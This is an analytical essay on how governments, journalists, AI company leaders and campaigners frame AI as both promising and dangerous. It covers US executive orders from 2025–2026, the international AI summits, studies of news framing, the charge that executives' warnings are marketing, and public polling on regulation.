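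The study covers only states that had already taken an interest in AI. The researchers did not interview the committee members, who may have had worries they left out of a public report, and the reports do not have the force of law. The comparison with the repository is also uneven, because its compilers chose documents that catalogue risks, and almost any general report would mention fewer. That choice would not explain why some risks appear more often in the committees' reports than in the repository's documents, so the pattern in the table is more informative than the totals.

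### From "promise and peril" to "dominance"

The federal government abandoned the framing while many of these committees were still at work. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, and three days later signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It also directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered this policy.

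Trump kept the "promise" half of the framing, which he described as human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The only danger he attributed to AI systems themselves was "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The peril was now that regulators might cause America to lose its lead. In Entman's terms, this loss had become the problem, existing policy was the cause, and removing that policy was the remedy.

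Six months later, at the launch of the administration's AI Action Plan, Trump said that America had started the AI race and "is going to win it", CIO Dive reported. The plan was less one-sided than the speech. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists deregulation but also evaluations of AI models, research into how they work, and measures against biological threats. Officials could evidently continue some work on AI's risks if they presented it as part of winning.

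Trump made his most explicit use of the race framing that December, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies could win only without "cumbersome regulation". He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. His main example of an obstacle to winning was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he thought might force AI models to produce false results. State committees had mentioned discrimination more often than any other single risk.

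Even so, Trump wanted a national standard that protected children, respected copyright and safeguarded communities, and he told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. Voters already recognise the harms these measures address. Like the state committees, he didn't mention systems that escape human control. The two framings led officials who disagreed strongly about regulation to the same omission.

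### The summits after Bletchley

International language changed more gradually. A week after the Bletchley summit, the British government told lawmakers that "if we are to seize the benefits of AI, we must tackle the risks" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Four of the summit's five objectives concerned risk and safety, and the fifth was to show that safe development would let people use AI for good. Governments and companies agreed to test frontier models before and after release. The British government also commissioned a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

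At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments put innovation and inclusion beside safety. France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and its declaration concerned inclusive and sustainable AI. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States declined to sign. Britain also declined, partly because its officials thought the text did not address national security enough. India hosted the following summit in New Delhi in February 2026, called it the AI Impact Summit and organised it around people, planet and progress.

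The change in summit titles from safety to action to impact does not necessarily mean that governments had stopped worrying. The host chooses the title, and countries that build no frontier models may reasonably care more about access to AI than about testing it. Safety work also continued. Bengio's team published a full report shortly before the Paris summit and another before the one in New Delhi. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit, but the institute's staff kept testing frontier models and later built the Zero Energy network.

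### The order of June 2026

Washington's AI policy changed while its language stayed the same. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had worried officials since its launch in April. The White House prepared an order that would give the government access to the most advanced models before release, and invited technology executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign it.

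The White House cancelled the ceremony hours before it was due. Lawfare reported that phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders had led to the cancellation. The most prominent objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. A narrower objection was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed a revised order that reduced the period of government access from 90 days to 30.

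The White House's new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens much like Trump's two earlier ones. He wrote that the United States leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In a later clause, quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, he denied creating any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House also posted on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models.

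Yet Trump also told the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this the "scaffolding" for a mandatory system, because a government must be able to identify dangerous models before it can stop them. By this account, the new order gave regulators a stronger starting point than Biden's had.

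Officials soon went well beyond voluntary review. Ten days after the signing, they sent the export-control letter that made Anthropic suspend two models. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the letter "standardless". On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company agreed under pressure and objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default".

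Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The think tank considers the framework voluntary in name only and calls the result de facto licensing. That description is accurate insofar as companies could no longer safely assume they could release a frontier model without the government's consent. But licensing authorities usually publish their criteria, and these officials had not.

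### Whether the words or the policy changed first

In 2025 the new framing preceded the new policy. The Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation, and to support AI development based on "human flourishing", a phrase Trump used again in January. But this sequence doesn't show that the framing caused the policy, because an election came between the platform and the repeal. Voters put different people in charge, for reasons that mostly had little to do with AI, and those people brought both the framing and the policy.

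In 2026, policy changed before the rhetoric did. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a White House that intervened company by company while still saying AI shouldn't be regulated. The most likely cause of the interventions was a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Officials who saw AI development as a race had as much reason as anyone to fear such a model, since an adversary could use it too.

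The race framing still influenced the details. The objection about China came before the government reduced its period of access from 90 days to 30. The framing may also have encouraged secrecy, because an administration that has called regulation the main obstacle to winning will find it awkward to publish regulations. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that Trump prefers to govern through broad executive discretion and bypass ordinary rulemaking. By this account, the June order continued his usual approach. Lawyers at Fenwick, by contrast, called it a "significant shift" from the administration's earlier policy (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, 2026). Both can be right, since the administration changed its mind about whether to intervene but kept its usual way of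 doing so.

In Britain, official language shifted from safety to security in 2025, but the testing continued. A researcher who only counted words in official texts would have wrongly concluded that British policy changed greatly that year and that American policy barely changed in June 2026. Researchers who study the news also mostly count words, so their findings need similar care.

### How common the race framing was in the news

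Americans were reading about an AI race long before Trump made it official policy. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It looked for four frames: competition, killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. To find the competition frame, for example, it searched for terms such as "arms race" or "Sputnik" within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

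Competition was the most common, with 1,702 occurrences. A world without work had 688, the gold rush 670 and killer robots 480. As a share of articles about AI, competition and killer robots both peaked in 2015, when they were almost equally common, and the gold rush peaked in 2018.

However, only 2.6 percent of the articles about AI contained any of the four frames. Imbrie and colleagues concluded that more than 95 percent of coverage used neither these frames nor any other identifiable one. But a search for four frames can't show that the articles used no others. A journalist can present AI as a source of large benefits and large harms without using any phrase that a search would catch.

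The news coverage also includes press releases. PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute them, account for 509 of the 1,702 occurrences of the competition frame, or about 30 percent. A good deal of the talk about a race therefore came from organisations describing themselves, and companies trying to attract investors have an obvious reason to say they are ahead.

Rivalry was less prominent in Spanish-language news. Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, compared 836 English articles from Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States with 826 Spanish ones from Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Spain, all published between 2019 and July 2024. Software grouped words that tended to occur together into 20 topics for each language. The researchers read typical articles and sorted the topics into six broader narratives, including AI against humans, technology as business,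 surveillance, and data politics.

Competition between companies and between the United States and China formed distinct topics only in the English articles. Spanish-language journalists wrote more about jobs, education and European regulation. The race therefore looks more like a concern of countries close to the competing companies and governments than a plain fact about AI. A reader in Argentina, for example, may care more about whether AI will replace their job than about which American company builds it.

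### Benefits, costs and the people journalists quote

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) is the study closest to the promise-and-peril framing. Three trained graduate students read 208 articles about AI from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, and recorded which benefits and costs each one mentioned and which dominated. The articles were published from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so they cover a quieter period than the present.

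| Newspaper | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Washington Post* | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| *The New York Times* | 60 | 43% | 38% |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 27% | 58% |
| All three | 208 | 37% | 46% |

The overall lead for benefits comes from the *Journal*, which published nearly half of the articles. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would dominate in about 42 percent of articles and costs in about 40 percent.

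About half of the articles emphasised either benefits or drawbacks but also mentioned the other, and a third mentioned only one of the two. Mentioning both is not enough to count as the promise-and-peril framing, which also argues that society must act in time. A review of a useful program that sometimes crashes mentions both but makes no such argument. The drawbacks in the articles were mostly of this ordinary kind. More than half of the articles mentioned technical shortcomings, and disappointment with AI was more common than hype. About a quarter mentioned bias or inequality, five of the 208 mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

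The balance of benefits and costs in an article depended heavily on whom it cited. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12 percent of those that cited only other people or nobody. University researchers who described their own systems were optimistic too, so the effect isn't limited to companies. Activists appeared in just eight articles, seven of which emphasised costs.

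These figures don't prove that the sources changed the journalists' minds, because the subject of an article may determine both its sources and its tone. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company and probably write a fairly positive article, while one investigating a faulty policing system will call other people. Journalists can also disagree with the people they quote. In the *Times*, 38 percent of the articles that cited only interested parties still emphasised costs, compared with 7 percent in the *Journal*.

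Earlier research supports the idea that tone depends on the subject. In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) used software to sort 3,098 articles into 14 groups by vocabulary. The articles appeared in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* between January 2010 and May 2021. The software also searched them for four kinds of risk: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and disinformation. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one, and the coverage became more critical over time. The number of articles about governance rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019.

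Nguyen and Hekman found that 69 percent of articles about governance mentioned biased data, compared with 11 percent of articles about the technology's development. So journalists as a group covered both promise and peril, but often in different articles. Someone who read only about new inventions could form a much more positive view of AI than someone who read about regulation, even in the same newspaper.

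Nguyen and Hekman stretch the term "frames" by applying it to their 14 groups. A group whose typical words include "car", "driving" and "autonomous" is about self-driving vehicles, but the words don't show what problem the writers saw, whom they blamed or what they wanted done, because one journalist could use them to argue for a ban and another for a subsidy.

The claim that AI is inevitable matters most for whether people can steer it, but it is also the hardest to count. Paganoni and Becerra conclude that journalists present AI as ubiquitous and inevitable while calling on people to exploit its potential or guard against its risks. Migineishvili and colleagues found the same combination in the state reports, which described AI as unstoppable and then urged immediate action. Kurzweil's position was awkward for the same reason. Inevitability and calls to action are compatible if AI's arrival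 is inevitable but its effects are not, although few of the writers seem to have made that distinction.

Still, Paganoni and Becerra's evidence that journalists treated AI as inevitable is weaker than their evidence about topics. They removed every word except nouns before running the topic analysis, which excluded words such as "will", "must" and "inevitable". Their conclusion about inevitability therefore depends on a close reading of selected articles, and they don't count how many journalists took this view. They also took at most 100 articles from each outlet, and they found the Spanish ones through the newspapers' own search engines, which favoured recent stories. The proportions they report are therefore a better guide to their sample than to the news as a whole.

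### What counting cannot show about influence

None of these studies can show that a framing changed a policy. A count of articles gives the same weight to a front-page investigation and a short item that hardly anyone opened. It also doesn't measure whether readers agreed with the framing, which takes polls and experiments.

The direction of influence is also unclear. As Vicsek and colleagues point out, elite newspapers can affect what officials think, but officials and companies also supply journalists with information and stories. Articles about AI governance multiplied in the late 2010s, and large AI laws followed. Journalists may have prompted legislators to act, or they may have been reporting on legislators who were already at work. Some events also lead to both coverage and legislation. ChatGPT, for example, would have produced more articles and more bills even if news coverage had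 no influence on legislators.

Omissions are even harder to measure, because researchers must first decide what to look for. Migineishvili and colleagues checked state committee reports against a long list of risks, which is how they noticed that no committee had discussed AI with goals of its own. None of the news studies gives a figure for how often journalists raised the option of not building a system. If they rarely did, that omission may have shaped the debate more than the balance of benefits and risks did, but nobody has measured it.

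Following one decision closely can reveal more than counting thousands of articles. The draft of the June 2026 order had a 90-day period, the final text had a 30-day one, and a reported objection came between them. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump had postponed the ceremony out of concern that such a policy could weaken America's technological edge. Together, these events are fairly good evidence that the race framing mattered. But the people who telephoned the White House included leaders of the industry that the order would have slowed down. They may have persuaded Trump because he believed in the race, or because he wanted to help the industry and could cite the race as a respectable reason.

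## How AI companies and campaigners use the framing

Technology leaders who opposed the June order cited the race with China. In public essays and speeches, though, the heads of the leading labs usually describe both great benefits and great dangers. Few companies talk about their own products this way, but it helps the speaker in several ways.

AI company leaders can use the framing to acknowledge danger while continuing to build. In *The Intelligence Age*, a short essay from September 2024, Sam Altman conceded that AI would not be "an entirely positive story", but added in the same sentence that "the upside is so tremendous that we owe it to ourselves" to work out how to handle the risks. He mentions the danger without changing his plans, a move Emilio Barkett calls "qualified acknowledgment" in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026).

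A company can also use the framing to present itself as the responsible builder. OpenAI's founders announced it as a nonprofit in 2015 and wrote that they wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In *Afraid of AI?* (Los Angeles Times, 2023), the columnist Brian Merchant quotes the announcement and argues that journalists and scientists therefore treated OpenAI as a research institute for years and scrutinised it less. By the time he wrote, it had become a "capped" for-profit company with a $10 billion Microsoft deal.

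Someone who warns of a danger can pass the duty to act to others. In May 2023 Altman warned a US Senate hearing about the dangers of advanced AI and asked Congress to regulate it. Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), points out that Altman also had a business that addressed the problem, Worldcoin, which offered an identity and financial system for "the age of AI". But a sincere lab caught in a collective action problem would also ask for regulation, because it can't bind its rivals.

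People who disagree about AI can sign the same text. In July 2026, employees of competing labs asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI down. Someone who expects human extinction and someone who only wants more time for testing could both support that request.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

By February 2023, when Altman published "Planning for AGI and beyond", OpenAI was openly describing AI as both promising and dangerous. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost all intellectual work as well as people. Altman called the transition to superintelligence "perhaps the most important – and hopeful, and scary – project in human history", in a passage that Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes. Hopeful and frightened readers can both agree with this, and either way OpenAI's work seems supremely important. In 2015 the founders had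 offered the lack of a profit motive as a reason to trust them. That reason no longer applied by 2023, and openly fearing its own product may have helped the company look careful.

DeepMind's founders described their plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Demis Hassabis still emphasises science. In a 2025 interview that Belsunces Gonçalves quotes, he said that AGI could solve "root-node problems", such as curing terrible diseases and finding new energy sources, after which people would "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". He also acknowledges the dangers and backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in 2026.

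Outsiders can check one of the two companies' promises more easily than the other. Hassabis can point to AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts protein structures and for which its creators won a Nobel Prize. A promise to manage the transition to superintelligence well is much harder to check before the transition is over.

### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei wrote a separate essay on each half of the framing. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he described what might happen if everything went right. AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, defeat most diseases and help lift billions of people out of poverty. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he repeated his definition of "powerful AI" word for word and asked what could go wrong with such AI.

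He began the first essay by explaining why he usually talks about risks. AI's development and many of its benefits seemed inevitable to him because market forces drive them, while people's actions could greatly change the risks. He also thought an AI company praising AI could sound like a propagandist. But he decided fear was not enough to motivate people and that "we need hope as well".

This explanation contains a one-sided version of claim 4, that people can steer the outcome. If the benefits will mostly arrive anyway, steering means reducing risks, and not building the technology is ruled out from the start.

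Barkett focuses more on another part of the opening, where Amodei says he is "turned off" by AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Amodei then predicts an end to most disease and a doubling of the human lifespan. Barkett thinks the disclaimer gives Amodei more authority to prophesy, and finds much the same approach in Altman's essay. Both men present AI as the next step in human history and make their companies seem indispensable without discussing their commercial interests.

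The criticism of the disclaimer is partly unfair, because Amodei does limit his forecasts. He lists five things that would slow down even a very capable AI, including the speed of laboratory experiments and the rules for clinical trials, and he rejects the idea that it would transform the world within days. Barkett replies that this reasoning mainly makes the forecasts look calculated. But if even a cautious forecast counts as prophecy in disguise, as a confident one counts as prophecy, no optimistic forecast could pass. The similarity between the essays is better evidence, because competitors have reasons to sound different. Still, Barkett examined only two essays and didn't compare them with essays by executives in other industries, such as biotechnology, who may write the same way.

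In the second essay, Amodei describes five kinds of danger: AI that acts on its own aims, misuse by people who want to cause destruction, misuse by people who want to seize power, economic disruption, and indirect effects of rapid change. He generally describes a danger and then possible "Defenses". For example, he expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar work within one to five years. In response, he calls for better data on how businesses use AI, and wants AI companies to encourage customers to do more with the same staff instead of cutting jobs. He also discusses employers' duties to their workers, philanthropy and progressive taxes.

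The remedies make the essay more useful than a bare warning, but they are much smaller than the danger it describes. Amodei calls them "ways to buy time", because "In the end AI will be able to do everything". He hopes AI will then help people restructure the economy. Anthropic already does several of the things he proposes, such as publishing data on how people use its models.

For that reason, Kahn called the essay a "novella-length marketing message" as well as a call to action. He noted that Amodei often offers Claude's constitution, the principles on which Anthropic trains its models, as protection against some danger. The constitution also distinguishes Claude from its competitors. Kahn thought Amodei's remedies suited his company's brand, though he didn't think Amodei was insincere. Quartz was less charitable, describing Amodei as a billionaire who begs society to restrain a technology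 his company is racing to build.

Many readers probably heard only about the peril. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the essay as a "warning to the world", and Kahn observed that headlines focused on the risks and lost jobs. An author who balances promise and peril across two essays has little control over which side other people repeat.

Near the end of the second essay, Amodei wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He thought AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. He allowed for only "a slight moderation", in which democracies deny chips to authoritarian countries and use the resulting lead to proceed more carefully. Less than eight months later he was calling on the labs to slow down. This was only a partial reversal, because he still opposed a halt and had written in January that stronger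 evidence of danger would justify stronger rules. The change is still a good reason for caution when someone who builds AI calls an option impossible.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

Merchant published his column in March 2023, the same week as the letter asking for a six-month pause. Altman had recently said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology his company was selling. Merchant asked why a chief executive would keep saying this, and answered that "apocalyptic AI marketing" helps sell the product in two ways. It makes people curious to try something so powerful. More importantly, it frightens businesses, which he expected to supply most of OpenAI's income. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s often automated their factories because they feared falling behind competitors.

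Merchant's example was a paper by researchers from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, who estimated that language models could affect at least half of the tasks in about 19 percent of jobs. That estimate may worry workers but interest employers who want to cut costs.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists other ways talk of extinction can benefit a company: it can attract investors, draw attention away from copyright and surveillance, and let executives support regulation of future systems while avoiding rules on the ones they sell now. The linguist Emily Bender made a similar complaint three years later, according to the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab (2026). She described the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts people from environmental damage and exploited workers.

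Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, made a related charge against critics in 2021, when he introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on a technology's hype and adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the idea to emotion AI, software that is supposed to recognise people's feelings. A campaigner who warns that governments will use it to manipulate whole populations has accepted the manufacturers' claim that it works. The warning may help manufacturers sell the software to employers and police forces, where its mistakes do real harm.

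This is good advice about products that don't work, but it applies poorly to those that do, because critics have to describe what a product can do to explain its danger. Much of Merchant's case also depended on the claim that OpenAI was exaggerating, which is harder to argue in 2026.

Paul Barrett updated the charge in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (2026), published four days after Amodei's September essay. He credits Merchant with exposing "doom marketing", but his own complaint is about responsibility. He calls the executives' warnings a "misdirection play", meant to forestall government oversight and hide their reluctance to regulate themselves. In his view, they talk about AI as if they were passive witnesses and ask for national or global rules that will take years to agree, when each company could impose stricter testing on itself at once. Barrett writes that if Amodei believes AI development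 must slow down, he should slow down his own company.

The computer scientist Cal Newport had made much the same complaint in June. He coined the term "doom trolling" for executives who describe the harms their models will cause "while acting helpless to do anything" about them, as quoted in Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’*. According to Barrett, Newport later traced the executives' outlook to unusual philosophical movements in Silicon Valley. That theory fits badly with Merchant's, since people who sincerely hold strange beliefs aren't exaggerating to make sales. Barrett's demand doesn't depend on which theory is right, because executives can slow down their own companies whether or not they are sincere.

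This makes Barrett's version of the charge the strongest. Amodei partly met the demand in November by delaying a training run, though the delay gained very little time.

### How promises attract money

Sociologists have studied the effects of technological promises for more than twenty years, in a field called the sociology of expectations. Its central idea is that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. For example, a researcher's promise of a breakthrough can attract investors and skilled people, and lead competitors to start their own projects because they don't want to miss out. All this work makes the breakthrough more likely. A promise can therefore be sincere, profitable and partly self-fulfilling at once.

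For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Vassilis Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain about the promises made for AI. They worried that hype would make people expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Yet many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and secure funding. Investors had already lost trust in the field in the mid-1970s and again around 1990, after researchers promised too much, although useful work continued in both periods.

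Frightening forecasts can attract resources in a similar way. A government convinced that AI may be catastrophic may pay for safety research and testing, and may also want its own country to build the technology first. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises and threats together sustain what he calls "deep hype". Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but promises about the distant future of civilisation can keep attracting money because nobody can check them yet.

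Some forecasts about AI fit this description, but many have dates. Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs will be testable by 2031. Kahn checked an earlier one, made at the beginning of 2025, that AI would write up to 90 percent of software code within six to nine months. This was largely true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was about 20 to 40 percent. The forecast was wrong about the economy as a whole, yet the share had been close to zero three years before. Belsunces Gonçalves also relies on doubts about whether AGI is feasible, which have become much less convincing since he wrote.

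*Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence* (Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski, 2024) argues that the term "AI" is so vague that people associate specialised systems with promises about general intelligence. The success of a program that reads medical scans can make a forecast about superintelligence seem more credible than it should. The same vagueness affects warnings, because people can treat a biased hiring program as evidence that a future system will escape human control, though that evidence is weak.

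### What a speaker's motive can show

Many people who warn about AI have little to sell. Marketing is a poor explanation for the warning of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, because he left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. According to Fortune (2026), he puts the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent.

Other examples are weaker. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 amid disputes over safety, but then founded his own AI company. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) defends Elon Musk by pointing out that he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before critics first called his warnings a sales tactic. The donation suggests his concern was real, but it can't show that his later warnings were disinterested, because he has since built a competing lab.

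The companies' behaviour doesn't fit the marketing theory very well either. A critical Mother Jones article on AI advertising (2026) describes campaigns that make the technology look "cozy and helpful". If fear sold products to ordinary customers, the advertisements would probably use more of it. Companies may still want to impress investors and officials with dangerous abilities, but this can backfire. Officials who believe a model is dangerous can take it off the market, as they did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

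Some companies have also made sacrifices for safety. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests, a decision that is hard to explain as advertising. Smaller sacrifices are harder to interpret. Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's safety work has made its models more reliable and easier to control, and that business customers value both. This spending may therefore be a sound investment as well as a sacrifice.

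A warning can be true even if the motive behind it is purely selfish. Companies that sell fire alarms profit from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Motive does affect how much a warning adds to other evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some danger is serious. A company would issue a warning 90 percent of the time if the danger were serious, and 80 percent of the time if it were not, because warnings also bring attention. The company's warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 22 percent. Suppose instead that a researcher would resign to give a warning 30 percent of the time if the danger were serious, but only 5 percent of the time if it were not. The researcher's warning should raise the estimate from 20 percent to 60 percent.

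So a listener who suspects the company's warning is marketing should largely ignore it, but has no reason to conclude that the danger is small. The researcher's warning also deserves some caution. The labs employ thousands of people, so a few might resign in alarm even if the danger were minor, and those who see no danger rarely resign to announce it. Test results from outside the companies, such as the AI Security Institute's, are better evidence than anyone's willingness to speak.

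Some critics of the industry have come to distrust the charge that talk of AI's promise and peril is marketing. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, argue that dismissing AI as hype, or warnings about it as advertising, is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is happening. They worry about jobs, the far right and officials who revoke visas because of what AI tools flag. Critics who insist that AI is mostly a con will find it hard to explain why it works so well for the people they oppose.

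### Why campaigners disagree about the framing

Campaigners, unlike companies, have to persuade people who like using AI to support restrictions on it. Describing both promise and peril helps them avoid looking like enemies of technology. The Future of Life Institute used this framing in its 2023 pause letter and in an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The 2025 statement began with the health and prosperity that AI tools might bring, then called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

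Other campaigners find the framing too reassuring. Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* that governments should "shut it all down". If building superintelligence would probably cause extinction, giving promise and peril equal space misrepresents the odds.

They also object that the framing makes some positions look more respectable than others. In the 2026 essay, Amodei criticised "doomerism", by which he meant treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and complained that some of the "least sensible voices" had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024. He feared that their demands for extreme action would produce a backlash. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this "asymmetric bothsidesism" and accused Amodei of presenting himself as the reasonable man between two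 extremes. The objection is fair insofar as a position is not more likely to be true because it lies midway between two others. Amodei may still be right about the backlash, but that would not show that the demands were unnecessary.

Campaigners against present harms reject the framing for nearly the opposite reason: they think it makes AI sound too impressive. Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, said in 2023 that claims of "human-competitive intelligence", a phrase from the pause letter, were one of the biggest harms of language models. Her objection is weaker now that AI outperforms people at many difficult tasks, but it explains why campaigners who wanted more regulation still refused to support the letter.

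The framing's great practical strength is that it helps build coalitions. People who disagree about why AI is dangerous, or how dangerous it is, can still agree on a next step. The Bletchley Declaration brought the United States and China together in this way. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed the 2025 statement. If every camp published only its own warnings, officials could more easily justify doing nothing by saying that the experts disagree.

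Coalitions between AI companies and campaigners may depend more on leaving out the remedy than on mentioning the benefits. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It mentioned no benefits and proposed no policy, and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it. None of them signed the Future of Life Institute's two texts, which praised AI's benefits but asked for a pause or a ban. Three statements are limited evidence, but they suggest that lab leaders are more willing to acknowledge AI's dangers than to accept a particular limit.

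Campaigners can test their wording on the public, but they must also decide what their coalition is for. A vague text can win research funding, outside testing and disclosure rules, which most signatories want anyway. It will probably fail when somebody has to decide whether to stop a particular training run, because the signatories never agreed on that. Campaigners who expect to need a halt therefore have good reason to call for one from the beginning, even if fewer people sign.

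## What polls and experiments show about its effect on opinion

Most Americans already expect both benefits and harms from AI, so a speaker who mentions both is largely agreeing with the audience. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. About 75 percent thought AI would be at least somewhat beneficial for society, and about 86 percent thought it would be at least somewhat risky. Those figures add up to 161 percent, so at least 60 percent of respondents must have given both answers.

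On five-point scales, though, 49 percent of them chose one of the two highest ratings for AI's risk to society, while about a quarter did so for its benefit. Only 24 percent rated the risk to themselves that highly. About 27 percent agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, and about half disagreed.

Most of the public therefore accepts at least a mild version of the first two of the six claims. The answers provide much less evidence about the other four.

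The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults from February and March 2026. Of those surveyed, 42 percent expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years, 17 percent expected a positive effect, and 32 percent expected equal amounts of both. Among those who expected equal amounts of both, 57 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 83 percent of those who expected a very negative effect and 43 percent of those who expected a very positive one.

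The mixed group was less eager for regulation than the public as a whole, 65 percent of which said the government had done too little. The gap is not much larger than the likely margin of error, since the group contained only about 425 people. But it suggests that the framing could raise demand for regulation by convincing optimists that AI is also dangerous, or lower it by convincing pessimists, who are more numerous, that AI also has great benefits.

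A poll can't show whether either of these things happens, because people with mixed expectations may differ from others in many ways, including how they judge existing policy. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of how such attitudes depend on one another, found that support for legal requirements depended heavily on whether people thought the European Union's regulation was adequate. People who took more interest in AI knew more about that regulation, but their interest was not directly linked to support for it. The main finding is partly circular, since anyone who thinks current rules are inadequate will probably want more of them. Still, two people can have the same hopes and fears about AI and disagree about whether the government has already done enough.

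### The options that pollsters offer

Support for regulation also depends on what a pollster offers as the alternative. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulating advanced AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78 percent when voters had to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation.

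| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% to 21% |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| A ban on a local data centre, or a data centre under no AI-specific rules | 57% chose the ban |
| A ban on a local data centre, or a data centre with safeguards | 38% chose the ban, 47% the safeguards |

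The two data centre questions are the most informative because the pollsters described the ban in the same words in each. Support for the ban fell by 19 points once voters could choose a data centre with safeguards. Many of the people who chose the ban evidently cared more about having rules than about keeping data centres out.

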